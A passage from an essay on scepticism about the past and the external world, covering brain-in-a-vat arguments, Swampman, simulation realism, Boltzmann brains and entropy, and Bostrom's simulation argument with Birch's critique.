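A cautious person might agree that accepting scepticism is irrational, but suspend judgement about it rather than reject it. Rinard argues that this position is also unstable. If this person believes that she ought to suspend judgement, she does so because of a complex argument, and she has to suspend judgement about complex arguments too. She is then unsure whether her belief is rational. If she suspends judgement about that as well, she has no reason left for her position, so if she saw her hands and felt inclined to believe in them, she could not say why she shouldn't.

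Rinard adds that rationality must permit at least one attitude towards any given claim, since otherwise rationality could not guide us. If believing scepticism and suspending judgement about it are both irrational, Ruth should believe that scepticism is false. Rinard does not say which premise of the vat argument is mistaken.

Satta's *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism* offers sceptics three ways to resist. One is to deny only that we have knowledge. Some philosophers think that knowledge requires a justification that could not possibly mislead us, but that most of our ordinary beliefs have a weaker justification that is still good. Sceptics who hold this view can go on trusting complex reasoning without claiming to know its results. This reply works, but it makes scepticism fairly mild, because anyone who adopts it can agree that Ruth is justified in believing that Monday happened.

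The second reply is that a sceptic may care more about having true beliefs than about being rational. We normally take a charge of irrationality seriously because rational people tend to be right more often. But Rinard has not shown that people who follow these particular principles of rationality have more accurate beliefs, or offered any evidence that scepticism is false. Satta concludes that a sceptic whose evidence seems to favour scepticism may keep accepting it.

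The reply identifies a real limit, since Ruth's five-minute-old copy could follow Rinard's reasoning as well as Ruth can, and would wrongly conclude that she knows a good deal about Monday. But the reply assumes that the sceptic can still tell what her evidence favours. She worked that out by a long argument, and if her conclusion is true, she has only an untrustworthy apparent memory of having done so. If she says that accuracy matters more to her than rationality, she still has to explain why she thinks scepticism is accurate.

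Satta's third reply defends suspending judgement. When people have no good reason to believe or disbelieve a claim, they normally suspend judgement and need no further argument that doing so is rational. If suspending judgement is the default, the rule that people must endorse their own attitudes might apply to beliefs but not to suspended judgements. Rinard extends the rule to both mainly because a single rule is simpler. That is a weak reason, since someone who suspends judgement makes no claim about the world that could turn out false. So Rinard has a much better case against believing scepticism than against being undecided about it.

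### Half a second of impressions

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, agrees that doubt about space brings doubt about time, but draws a different lesson. He complains that philosophers who set out to doubt the external world tend to weigh some arguments, go for coffee and return to work as if they still knew what they had been doing that morning. If they took the doubt seriously, they would be left with perhaps half a second of impressions, apparent memories and half-finished thoughts. Ruth could not even be sure that she had carried the right digit in her multiplication.

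Godfrey-Smith thinks this defeats the project of setting aside everything doubtful and then working back to ordinary beliefs from whatever remains, but does not refute the sceptic. Someone who attempts the project "will get nowhere", he says, unless she can find an idea in her present mind that could have come from only one source, as Descartes thought he had done with the idea of God.

Hasan tried to start from almost as little in the argument about the crickets, and reached only a modest conclusion that depends on disputed assumptions about probability. Godfrey-Smith's moral therefore seems close to right, although "nowhere" may be too strong. It also assumes less than Rinard's, since it does not rely on principles about which combinations of attitudes are rational. The two are compatible, because it could be irrational for Ruth to accept scepticism even though she cannot use what is in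 her mind now to prove that Monday happened.

### Putnam and the recently captured brain

The vat argument assumes that a brain in a vat could have the same beliefs as Ruth. Hilary Putnam questioned this in 1981 by relying on content externalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* defines as the view that the contents of a person's thoughts depend partly on her physical or social surroundings. In Putnam's best-known example, Oscar lives on Earth, while his counterpart lives on a planet where the rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Neither knows any chemistry. When each points at a glass and says "That is water", Oscar is talking about water and his counterpart is talking about the other liquid, although nothing inside their heads explains the difference.

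Putnam applied this idea to a brain that has always been in a vat, in a universe that contains nothing else except the computer that stimulates it. Kraft (2020), in *Brains in a Vat and Memory*, reconstructs the argument along these lines:

1. In my language, "hand" refers to hands.
2. A speaker's word can refer to hands only if there is a causal connection between the speaker and hands.
3. A lifelong brain in a vat has no such connection, because its universe contains no hands.
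4. So in its language, "hand" does not refer to hands.
5. So I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

The same applies to the words "brain" and "vat". The brain's universe contains a brain and a vat, but they are not connected to its use of the words in the right way. So when the brain forms the words "I am a brain in a vat", it is not thinking that it is one. Ruth can think that she is a brain in a vat, so she is not one, and the thought is false.

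The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* comments that it is far from clear what Putnam's argument proves. Some critics think its first premise assumes what Putnam wants to show, and others point out that a brain in a vat could repeat the argument word for word. A simpler reply is to suppose that someone captured Ruth last year and put her brain in a vat. She learned the word "hand" from real hands and can still use it to refer to them. If she thinks that she is a brain in a vat, her thought is true, and Putnam's argument does not apply to her.

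Kraft objects that this version is too weak for the sceptic. If Ruth's memories from before the supposed capture are accurate, they give her plenty of evidence that it never happened. She remembers that nobody could keep a human brain alive in a vat, or run a computer powerful enough to replace its surroundings. The kidnappers would have had to take her without alarming her family or the neighbours, and she cannot think why anyone would go to such expense over her. The story also gives her no reason to doubt most of her beliefs about earlier years.

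So the sceptic has to attack memory as well. In Kraft's own story, an overcrowded alien planet holds a lottery. The aliens put each loser's brain in a vat, alter all its memories of the world, and send it into space believing it is living an ordinary human life. Everything it thinks it knows about neurosurgery, computers and kidnappers is false, so it has no evidence against the story. But its words still refer to the things it dealt with before, because a person can refer to something she completely misremembers. Someone whose beliefs about Churchill all come from false memories can still be wrong about Churchill.

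If Kraft is right, a sceptic who wants to avoid Putnam's argument in this way cannot doubt the external world without also doubting memory. This supports the first step of Rinard's argument on different grounds. It also affects two of Ruth's claims differently, because the alien's memories are false in detail but it did exist before now. For instance, it might remember its fifth birthday as its sixth, but it did have a fifth birthday. On Putnam's view of reference, its words need some such history to refer.

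Kraft's alien story also seems to suit a sceptic who wants to keep complex reasoning. In it, aliens altered the subject's memory last year and have not interfered since, so the subject can trust what it worked out this morning. But the sceptic would need a reason to doubt last year's memories and not this morning's. Kraft does exclude some stories, such as one about a robot whose beliefs someone constantly resets over WiFi, because anyone who took them seriously would have to doubt her present reasoning too. That reason does not exclude Rinard's one-minute brain, which can reason perfectly well as long as the reasoning fits within its minute.

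### What a new mind's words refer to

A mind with no history presents a harder problem. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. This "Swampman" walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it does not recognise these friends it has never met, and that its words mean nothing because it never learned them. He did not see how it could have any thoughts.

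If Davidson is right, there seems to be a quick proof that Ruth has a past. She is thinking about Monday's lunch, and a newly made mind cannot think about lunch, so she is not newly made. The proof resembles Baldwin's argument that the images in our apparent memories would be meaningless if there had been no past.

Many people will reject the second premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, internalists hold that the contents of our thoughts depend only on properties of our bodies, such as those of our brains. On that view, Swampman thinks exactly what Davidson would have thought. An externalist can also take a less extreme position than Davidson's, on which Swampman cannot think of a particular friend of Davidson's, whom it has never met, but may have some thoughts and will acquire more as it deals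 with chairs, soup and other people.

The first premise can also be doubted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some forms of externalism imply that people can be under the illusion that they are expressing a thought, for example when they use a name that refers to nobody. If Ruth had just come into existence, it might seem to her that she was thinking about lunch when she was not. Davidson could answer that a being with no thoughts cannot be mistaken about anything, but Ruth would then first have to establish that she has thoughts.

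Even if both premises are true, the past they establish need not be Ruth's. Kraft points out that one person can inherit a word's reference from others, as people today refer to mammoths without having met one. The makers of a one-minute brain could have copied its apparent memories from a real person's. The brain's word "lunch" would then trace back to real lunches, and the brain could think about lunch without ever having eaten it. So on the inheritance view, the proof shows that somebody existed earlier, but not that Ruth did. To conclude that she did, she would need Davidson's stricter view that each speaker must have learned the words herself.

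### Simulation realism and a past that nobody simulated

Putnam's lifelong brain cannot refer to ordinary hands, but perhaps its word "hand" refers to whatever produces its experiences of hands, such as certain data in the computer. In that case many of its beliefs could be true. David Chalmers holds a view of this kind, which he calls simulation realism. He thinks that if we live in a computer simulation, the tables and trees around us are real objects made of data, and most of our beliefs about them are true.

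One of Chalmers's arguments in *The Simulation Hypothesis* starts from the claim that physical theories describe the structure of the world, meaning how things behave and affect one another, rather than what they are made of underneath. On this view, a photon is whatever plays the role that physics assigns to photons. If data in a computer play that role, they are photons, and enough data playing the right roles also make up cups and hands. Discovering that we live in a simulation would be like discovering that someone created the world and that it consists of information at the deepest level, and it would not show that there are no cups or hands.

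Terence Horgan objects that a brain in a vat is plainly wrong about its surroundings. He thinks experience makes us directly aware of spatial properties, and nothing a metre from the brain has the shape the brain attributes to its table. Chalmers compares space with colour. Science has taught us that apples lack the simple, primitive redness they seem to have, but we are still correct to say that they are red. Relativity has similarly taught us that space is not quite as it appears, but people still have heights. Chalmers concludes that things in a simulation could also lack space as it appears to us and still stand in real spatial relations. Someone who thinks a table must be more than the right pattern of data will not be satisfied, but she then has to say what else a table must be.

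Simulation realism offers a reply to the vat argument that does not require Ruth to know that she is outside a simulation, which Chalmers thinks she cannot know. If a lifelong brain connected to a detailed simulated world can truly say "I am holding a cup", then Ruth's holding a cup does not entail that she is not such a brain. The closure principle therefore no longer leads from doubt about whether she is such a brain to doubt about whether she is holding a cup.

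The twin argument still holds, because "I had lunch on Monday" entails that Ruth did not begin a minute ago, whatever lunches are made of. Suppose a simulation started on Tuesday morning with her apparent memories, the damp shoes and the receipt. On Chalmers's view the shoes and the receipt are real, but the lunch did not happen, because no data played the role of Monday's lunch. Chalmers (2024) likewise concedes in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that whatever the simulators leave out of a small simulation does not exist. If the simulators had to simulate all of Monday to produce such detailed memories, the lunch may have happened, but only because they simulated it.

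Godfrey-Smith argues that anyone who suspects she is in a simulation should also suspect that somebody made up her memories. Chalmers rejects this, because a simulation realist can believe her world is simulated without doubting her memory or her background knowledge. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees that she *can*, but asks why she should trust memories that, on her own view, are controlled by hidden agents with unknown motives.

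Chalmers is right that living in a simulation does not entail having false memories. A simulation that has run for fourteen billion simulated years would contain a real Monday. But Ruth can learn from simulation realism only what would exist in a given simulation, and she also needs to know which kind she is in. Chalmers puts the probability that we are in a simulation at about 25% or more. Suppose Ruth accepts 25% and thinks that one in five simulated people has a made-up past. She should then be 5% confident that her own past is made up, and at most 95% confident that she had lunch on Monday. If she thought that four in five simulated people had made-up pasts, the limit would fall to 80%.

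## Boltzmann brains and the physics of false memories

If Ruth lives in a simulation with a false past, somebody invented that past. Some physical theories imply that brains with false memories could also form by accident, when particles moving at random happen to come together in the right arrangement. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, a nineteenth-century Austrian physicist whose work on heat suggested the idea.

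Russell claimed only that a five-minute-old world is logically possible, but Boltzmann brains seem to give a positive reason for doubt. If the universe lasts long enough, well-tested physics appears to imply that nearly every being with Ruth's apparent memories came into existence by chance and never had lunch on Monday.

### Entropy and chance

Imagine a box that holds ten gas molecules, each equally likely to be in the left half or the right. There are 1,024 ways to distribute them. Only one of these puts all ten molecules on the left, while 252 put five on each side. Someone who can see only how many molecules are in each half cannot tell those 252 arrangements apart. Entropy measures how many arrangements look the same in this way. Boltzmann's formula for it is

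$$S = k \log W,$$

where $W$ is the number of arrangements, the logarithm is the natural one, and $k$ is a constant now named after Boltzmann. A spread-out gas has high entropy because there are so many ways for it to be spread out.

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system never decreases. Boltzmann realised that this is only overwhelmingly probable. Molecules do sometimes gather in one half of a box, and the probability of such a fluctuation falls exponentially with the drop in entropy, $\Delta S$:

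$$P \propto e^{-\Delta S/k}.$$

In the small box, the arrangement with all ten molecules on the left has an entropy $k \log 252$ lower than the one with five on each side, so it is 252 times less likely. Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, considers an ordinary volume of gas with $10^{24}$ molecules. The probability of finding all of them on the left is a decimal point followed by about $3\times10^{23}$ zeroes and then a 1.

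Suppose a gas has been in a box for an immensely long time, and we find all of it in the left half. It may have gathered there directly from being spread throughout the box, or it may have gathered in one quarter and then begun to spread out again. With only 100 molecules, the probability of finding them all in a given half is about $10^{-30}$, and in a given quarter about $10^{-60}$. So the gas almost certainly came from a more spread-out state, which means its entropy was higher in the past, just as it will be higher in the future. This surprising result follows because the laws governing the molecules work equally well in both directions of time.

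### Why false records are likelier than real events

In the 1890s Boltzmann suggested that the universe might resemble this gas. Most of it would be in equilibrium, the state of highest entropy, and our region would be a rare, very large fluctuation. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, explains that Arthur Eddington found the flaw in this idea in 1931. Observers do not need a galaxy full of stars, and small fluctuations are exponentially more likely than large ones. In 2004 Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo concluded that the most common observer in such a universe would be a lone brain surrounded by disorder.

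In *The Thermodynamic Arrow*, Price applies the same reasoning to records of every kind. Entropy was lower in the sixteenth century than it is now, so in Boltzmann's universe a fluctuation that directly produces today's libraries, including the complete works of Shakespeare, is vastly more likely than one that first produces Shakespeare. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had pointed this out in 1939.

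Price imagines events in reverse to show why chance is more likely to produce Shakespeare's plays without Shakespeare than with him, absurd as that may seem. He starts in the future, when today's books and people have decayed into dust. For our world to appear, the dust has to assemble itself into books and people, which is extremely unlikely. To get back to Shakespeare, the same thing has to happen for several billion more people, which is even less likely.

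Ruth's body gives off heat at about 100 watts, which over a day raises the entropy of her surroundings by about $2\times10^{27}\,k$. The world's entropy was therefore lower on Monday than on Tuesday by at least that much. In a universe of random fluctuations, a world that begins on Tuesday, with the damp shoes and the false memories in place, is more likely than one that begins on Monday by a factor of at least $e^{2\times10^{27}}$.

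### Whether our universe would produce Boltzmann brains

Carroll estimates that entropy would have to drop by about $10^{66}\,k$ to make a single brain in the nearly empty universe of the far future. Whether this ever happens depends on how long the universe lasts. He compares two universes, each the size of our observable universe. One lasts for $10^{18}$ seconds, roughly the present age of our universe, and contains practically no Boltzmann brains. The other lasts for $e^{10^{122}}$ seconds and contains about $e^{10^{122}}$ of them. Both have the same number of ordinary observers, at most $10^{124}$ on his most generous estimate.

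In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If so, the universe will keep expanding for ever and end up almost empty, at a temperature just above absolute zero. Such a universe would resemble Boltzmann's eternal gas, so the standard model of cosmology seems to predict that Boltzmann brains will outnumber ordinary observers.

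Cosmologists have not agreed on a solution. Carroll has argued with two colleagues that space would settle into a quantum state in which nothing ever changes, so no brains could form, but he admits that this depends on a disputed view of what happens in such a state. The universe might also decay into a different form before any brains appeared. Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, describe a universe that returns exactly to its starting point after a limited time. Each cycle has a big bang, followed by too little time for Boltzmann brains to become the majority. The model works only if its energy levels have carefully chosen values, and the three cannot yet explain how space and time would arise from it.

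Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, says the problem is "still largely regarded an open question" and proposes to solve it by describing the universe's expansion as a growth in masses while space stays the same size. Heavier brains are exponentially less likely to form, so in this description ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains. But Shimon also holds that no observation could distinguish this description from the usual one. If the two are equivalent, it is hard to see how the number of brains could depend on which one we use.

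Norton doubts that the reasoning about gases carries over to brains. A gas in a closed box will eventually return close to any state it has been in, but the theorem that guarantees this need not apply to an infinite universe. The interaction responsible for some radioactive decay also behaves differently forwards and backwards in time. These are good reasons not to treat Boltzmann brains as an established prediction, although they don't show that such brains cannot form.

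### Why looking again does not help

Suppose the universe does last long enough. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, sets out what seems to follow. The vast majority of beings with exactly Ruth's experiences and apparent memories are Boltzmann brains. If she has no way to tell which of these beings she is, and divides her credence equally among them, she should be nearly certain that she is a Boltzmann brain. So if her credence that the universe lasts that long is 0.8, her credence that she has no past should be almost 0.8.

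Ruth may object that she is not a lone brain, since she has arms and is standing in a kitchen. But kitchens can form by chance too, and most kitchens exactly like hers would have done so. She might then try a test that Richard Feynman suggested to his students. If our surroundings were a fluctuation, we should expect a mess whenever we looked somewhere new. She looks out of the window and the street is in order. She looks again a second later and it is still there. Carroll replies that most beings who seem to remember passing this test are also fluctuations, and formed with that memory.

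Norton makes a better objection. A brain formed by chance need not have orderly memories. If, for each day of the past year, it is equally likely to remember a sunrise or no sunrise, only one such brain in $2^{365}$, or about $10^{110}$, will remember a sunrise every day. Norton calls the rest "batty brains". Ruth's memories are orderly, which they probably would not be if she were a Boltzmann brain picked at random.

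This counts against a universe full of Boltzmann brains if Ruth should think of herself as a random observer. Carroll doubts that she should. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in the atmosphere of Jupiter. If we reasoned as random observers of the solar system, being human would make us about 99% sure that these creatures do not exist, even though nobody had looked. He thinks Ruth should compare herself only with beings who have the same evidence. If he is right, Norton's point does little to reassure her. Dividing $e^{10^{122}}$ brains by $10^{110}$ lowers the exponent by only about 253, so among beings with her memories of the sunrises, Boltzmann brains still far outnumber ordinary people.

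One can also reject the idea that Ruth must be one of these beings. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, present a debate between a realist and an idealist. The idealist holds that Ruth is a pattern of information which many brains share, so asking which brain she is would be like asking whether the number five is the fingers of the left hand or the right. She can still ask what she will experience next. On the idealist's theory, the simplest continuation of her experience is the most likely, however many Boltzmann brains there are. The realist objects that it is unclear what a "self" is on this theory if it passes from one pattern to another. Even if the idealist is right about what Ruth should expect next, that does not answer her question, which was whether Monday happened.

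### The past hypothesis

People normally trust records because of what they believe about earlier conditions. *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) uses the example of footprints on a beach. A line of hollows shows that someone walked by only if the sand was smooth beforehand. If the sand could have started in any shape, the hollows might always have been there. We may believe the sand was smooth because the tide had come in, but our evidence for the tide consists of further records, and trusting those requires assumptions about still earlier conditions.

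These assumptions eventually lead back to the beginning of the universe. The philosopher David Albert gave the name "past hypothesis" to the assumption that the early universe had very low entropy. In modern cosmology, Price explains, this means that matter was spread out extremely smoothly about 100,000 years after the big bang. In a box of gas this would mean high entropy, but gravity pulls matter into clumps, so over cosmic distances a smooth arrangement is rare and unstable. As this smooth arrangement broke up, stars formed, including the Sun, which life on Earth depends on.

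According to the past hypothesis, the universe began in an orderly state and has become more disordered since. If we accept this, we no longer have to ask which fluctuation most easily produces Ruth's memories. In such a universe, people who remember lunch have usually had it. But this is a very large assumption. Price cites Roger Penrose's estimate that such a smooth beginning had a probability of $10^{-10^{123}}$. Carroll's figure for a lone brain, $e^{-10^{66}}$, is also tiny but enormously greater.

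Cosmologists seem to have plenty of evidence for the past hypothesis, above all the microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, but treating this radiation as a record assumes that records are reliable, which is what the past hypothesis was meant to justify. A telescope detects only the radiation that reaches it now, and Carroll points out that in a universe of fluctuations this radiation would most likely have formed nearby by chance. Ruth reasoned in the same circle when she tried to check her memory by remembering its successes.

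### Whether the belief undermines itself

Carroll thinks we can still reject a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains. Suppose that Ruth is a cosmologist and reasons as follows:

1. What I know of physics is good evidence that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers.
2. So I am probably a Boltzmann brain.
3. If I am, my supposed knowledge of physics got into my head by chance.
4. So I have no good reason to believe the first premise.

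Carroll, borrowing a term from Albert, calls a belief cognitively unstable if accepting it removes the grounds for accepting it. He concludes that a cognitively unstable theory cannot be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends that cosmologists give such theories a credence of zero, or very close to it, before they look at any evidence. He admits that his argument does not show that the theories are false.

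Chalmers endorses a version of the argument. He adds that once we give up the physics, we return to our original situation, in which it is extremely improbable that we are Boltzmann brains. Godfrey-Smith rejects this last step. He argues that if Boltzmann brains are physically likely, a great many minds are going through Carroll's reasoning and wrongly reassuring themselves. Learning this gives us a new reason for doubt, which remains even though it also affects the reasoning that led to it.

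Godfrey-Smith seems to be right. Suppose a pilot calculates from an instrument reading that the cabin has too little oxygen for anyone to think clearly. If the pilot is right, the calculation is untrustworthy, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that the instability is an illusion, and compares it with a case of unreliable vision. An example with numbers shows how this could be. A cupboard contains a hundred kinds of pill, and one kind, Scramble, makes people see one of the hundred labels at random. Ruth takes a pill without looking and then reads "Scramble" on the bottle. If she believes the label, she should distrust her eyes, and then she seems to have no reason to believe the label. But suppose people who have taken another pill misread its label as "Scramble" once in 10,000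 times. The probability that she took Scramble and read its name is $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$. The probability that she took something else and misread the label as "Scramble" is $0.99\times0.0001=0.000099$. These are nearly equal, so she should be about 50% confident that she took Scramble, and she has no reason to keep changing her mind.

Elga thinks a similar model removes the threat of instability from Boltzmann brains. If he is right, instability can't protect anyone from the conclusion. Suppose that Ruth would have had a credence of 0.3 in a universe full of Boltzmann brains before she learned any cosmology, and that cosmology raised it to 0.8. If she now disregards everything she learned, she returns to 0.3, which still leaves her with almost a 30% chance of having no past. To reach Carroll's figure she has to start near zero, and the instability of a belief doesn't justify starting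 there, because it isn't evidence that the belief is false.

Carroll could answer that nobody can do science without starting from a near-zero probability of being a Boltzmann brain. This is a practical reason, and perhaps a good one. In *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, Avni (2023) disagrees, concluding that cosmologists should not change their methods in response to the puzzle and that it may be rational to believe that one's brain is probably not on Earth.

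### Which evidence to trust

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, find a mistake at an earlier stage. The laws of physics connect what happens at different times. To discover them, physicists need to know how they set up their experiments as well as how the experiments turned out, and they know this only from records. So there are two possibilities:

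- If Ruth trusts the records, she has good reason to accept the laws. But she also has good reason to think that she is not a Boltzmann brain, since a Boltzmann brain's records are worthless.
- If she does not trust the records, she has no reason to accept the laws. She then has no reason to think that Boltzmann brains are common.

The usual argument uses the laws of physics but leaves out the records that support them. Rovelli and Wolpert compare this with a murder trial. One video shows that Bob, who had a motive, was in the house when John was shot with Bob's gun. A second video shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and firing it. A prosecutor who shows the jury only the first video can make Bob look guilty.

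This is a convincing objection to the argument, but someone who distrusts the records also has no reason to believe in Monday. Rovelli and Wolpert concede that our trust in records is circular. They defend that trust by saying that it gives us a coherent picture of the world that makes good predictions, and they compare Boltzmann brains to elves that hide very well. As with Ruth's agreeing memories, coherence cannot count against a rival that predicts the same present evidence. So they rely on a judgement that the rival was not credible to begin with. Most people would share that judgement, but it does not come from physics.

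In their later paper with Jordan Scharnhorst, Wolpert and colleagues make this explicit and are more even-handed. They treat the entropy of the universe as changing at random, by rules that are the same in both directions of time. The rules yield a history only once one specifies the entropy at some particular time, and they do not determine which time to choose. If one specifies only the present entropy, it was probably higher in the past, and we are Boltzmann brains. If one specifies only a low entropy at the big bang, it has probably been rising ever since, and our records are reliable.

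Wolpert and colleagues think a careful reasoner should use every entropy value she considers reliable, which for most cosmologists would mean both the present value and the value at the big bang. Requiring a history to match both values can rule out Boltzmann brains, although for some values entropy would have been falling in the very recent past. They do not claim to have shown that we are not Boltzmann brains, since a person who distrusts the evidence about the big bang will specify only the present value. They also do not think cognitive instability settles the matter. If a set of assumptions undermines itself, at least one is wrong, but we cannot tell from this which one.

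They also describe a stable version of the hypothesis. Suppose the fluctuation reached its lowest entropy in the year 1000. Everything since then happened much as we think, including Ruth's lunch and every experiment in modern physics, but Julius Caesar never lived, and the ruins of Rome formed by chance. Someone who believes this can trust the experiments that led her to believe it.

Boltzmann's formula makes a fluctuation in the year 1000 far less likely than one today. Someone who accepts the formula and rejects later dates only because they would undermine physics should therefore choose the latest date that leaves the evidence for physics intact. That date might be quite recent, since physicists have repeated most of the important experiments within living memory. Even if Carroll's argument works, it may support the belief that Ruth's Monday happened but not the belief that Caesar existed.

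## What someone inside a simulation could infer about the world outside it

The best-known argument about whether we live in a computer simulation starts from estimates of how powerful computers could become. People reached those estimates by studying this world. If this world is a simulation, the computer running it is somewhere else, where matter may behave differently, so the estimates may not apply to it. A cosmologist who decides that she is probably a Boltzmann brain has a similar problem, because she loses her reason to trust the cosmology that persuaded her.

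### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in 2003 in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*. He calls a civilisation posthuman when its technology, including its computers, is far beyond ours. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of the history that led up to such a civilisation, with conscious people in it. Bostrom concluded that at least one of these claims is true:

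- Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, that one in a thousand of those runs ancestor-simulations, and that each of those runs a billion. There would then be a thousand simulated histories for every real one. If each history contained about the same number of people, 99.9% of all people would be simulated.

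To show that a civilisation could afford so many simulations, Bostrom estimated the cost of one. He assumed that about 100 billion people have lived, for an average of 50 years or 1.5 billion seconds each, and that a human brain performs between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second. Simulating every human brain for its whole life would then take

$$10^{11}\times(1.5\times10^{9})\times(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{17})\approx10^{34}\text{ to }10^{37}\text{ operations.}$$

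Bostrom's total is about a tenth of this, but the difference hardly matters. He thought that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, so it could perform even the highest total in 15 millionths of a second. Simulating the surroundings need not add much, since the simulators only have to prevent people from noticing anything odd. They could leave out the inside of the Earth, highly compress distant stars, and make up what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks.

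The argument assumes that software can be conscious. Godfrey-Smith thinks there is only a 10% chance that a simulation could produce humanlike experience, so anyone who agrees with him can largely ignore the planet-sized computer scenario.

Bostrom also needs to get from a claim about people in general to one about Ruth. He thinks that if she knows what fraction of people are simulated, and has no evidence about whether she is one of them, her credence that she is simulated should equal that fraction. He compares this with a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people have it, Ruth should be 0.6 confident that she does. So if she is 0.7 confident that one of the first two claims is true, she should be at least about 0.3 confident that she lives in a simulation.

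### Birch's objection

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, thinks that Bostrom doubts some things and trusts others without a good reason for the difference. He points out that these three claims cannot all be true:

- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computation.
- We have no evidence that bears on whether we are simulated, such as evidence that our hands are physical and not simulated.
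- Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs good evidence about computation to work out how many simulations there could be. His comparison with DNA also requires that we have no evidence about whether we are simulated ourselves. If the DNA gave people red hair, Ruth would look in a mirror instead of relying on the 60% figure. But if she cannot tell whether her hands are physical, it is hard to see how she could know what a planet's worth of physical matter can compute.

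One could answer that the limits of computation are the same whatever a computer is made of, so Ruth can learn them from simulated machines. Birch replies that Bostrom himself suggests computers made of plasma or nuclear matter might be much faster than ordinary ones. The limits also depend on the laws of physics, which simulators can change.

Simulation realism, the view that simulated objects are real, does not solve the problem either. On this view, Ruth knows that she has hands and knows a good deal of physics, but this knowledge is about the simulated world, and Bostrom's estimate has to be about the computers outside it. Chalmers says that people in a simulation with invented laws may have true beliefs about their own world without knowing the laws outside it.

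Using an idea of Elga's, Birch does describe a situation in which selective doubt would be reasonable. Suppose Ruth learned that exactly the same experiences occur twice in her world, once in a human being and once in a simulation. Both Ruths would have the same beliefs about physics, and those beliefs would be true of the world that contains them both. She could then doubt which of the two she was without doubting her physics. But if she knew that bananas were a different colour in the simulation, she could no longer trust what she saw of bananas. Bostrom's argument doesn't require exact duplicates, only that simulated people generally see the true limits of computation. This would follow if nearly all simulators faithfully copied their own past, but Birch sees no reason to assume that they do.

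### Whether the argument works either way

Bostrom's reply does not require Ruth to know which kind of world she is in. Bostrom (2025) considers two cases in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. If we are not in a simulation, our physics is sound and leads to the three-way conclusion. If we are in one, the outer world evidently permits simulations, and the third claim is true anyway.

The second half of this does not follow, because Ruth could be simulated even if *most* people are not. Simulation might need so much computing power that running her alone takes a computer the size of a galaxy in the outer world. Birch therefore thinks the reply supports only a four-way conclusion, in which "I am simulated" is a separate possibility from "almost everyone is".

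He also denies that Ruth can work out from this weaker conclusion how confident to be. In the DNA example, if a clinic tells everyone that 60% of people carry the sequence, but its figures are reliable only for people who do not carry it, Ruth can no longer simply adopt 0.6 as her credence that she carries it. Similarly, her evidence about computers is reliable only if she is not simulated.

This is correct, but Bostrom may need very little to repair the argument, as a calculation shows. Suppose Ruth is sure that the first two of his claims are false, and thinks computing is equally likely to be plentiful or scarce in the outer world. If it is plentiful, 999 people in 1,000 are simulated, and if it is scarce, one in 1,000 is. People who are not simulated see how things really are. In both cases, the same proportion of simulated people see a world like ours, in which computing seems plentiful.

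| Share of simulated people who see plentiful computing | Ruth's credence that she is simulated |
|---|---|
| One in two | 0.998 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| One in a million | 0.001 |

Ruth should still be fairly confident that she is simulated, unless simulated people hardly ever see physics like ours. If she is simulated, the probability that computing is plentiful in the outer world is 0.999, because nearly all simulated people are in simulations run in worlds where it is plentiful. She can infer this without assuming that the outer world's laws resemble hers, but she has to treat herself as a random member of the population, which is the kind of reasoning Carroll rejected in the case of the creatures on Jupiter.

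Some philosophers would put the proportion in the left-hand column very low. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks most programs that could generate experiences would generate poor, fragmented and chaotic ones, unlike ours. He questions the objection that simulators would want their worlds to be coherent, asking why we are entitled to assume anything about their aims, or even that there are any simulators, since a computer might form by chance in the outer world.

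Chalmers thinks simulators would run simulations for the same reasons people do now, such as science, engineering and prediction. That is a sensible guess if the outer world is like ours. But Bostrom's argument was supposed to differ from traditional scepticism by drawing on what we know about technology. Godfrey-Smith objects that the argument is much weaker whenever its defenders have to fall back on "who knows why they'd do it?" It is also much weaker when they have to guess how often simulators show people physics like ours.

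### Whether Ruth can keep her memories

Ruth relies on her memory of reading about the limits of computation, and the physicists she read relied on their own memories and records. If simulators could have tampered with these memories and records, the problem is deeper than a difference between the laws inside and outside the simulation.

Godfrey-Smith's worry that a simulated person's memories may be "cooked up" therefore applies to Bostrom's argument too. Godfrey-Smith illustrates the worry with the film *Dark City*, in which people's memories are regularly replaced as part of something like an alien experiment. Simulators of this kind seem to him as likely as any other. Ruth would also have to give up her beliefs about what simulators probably want, because those beliefs rest on the same background knowledge.

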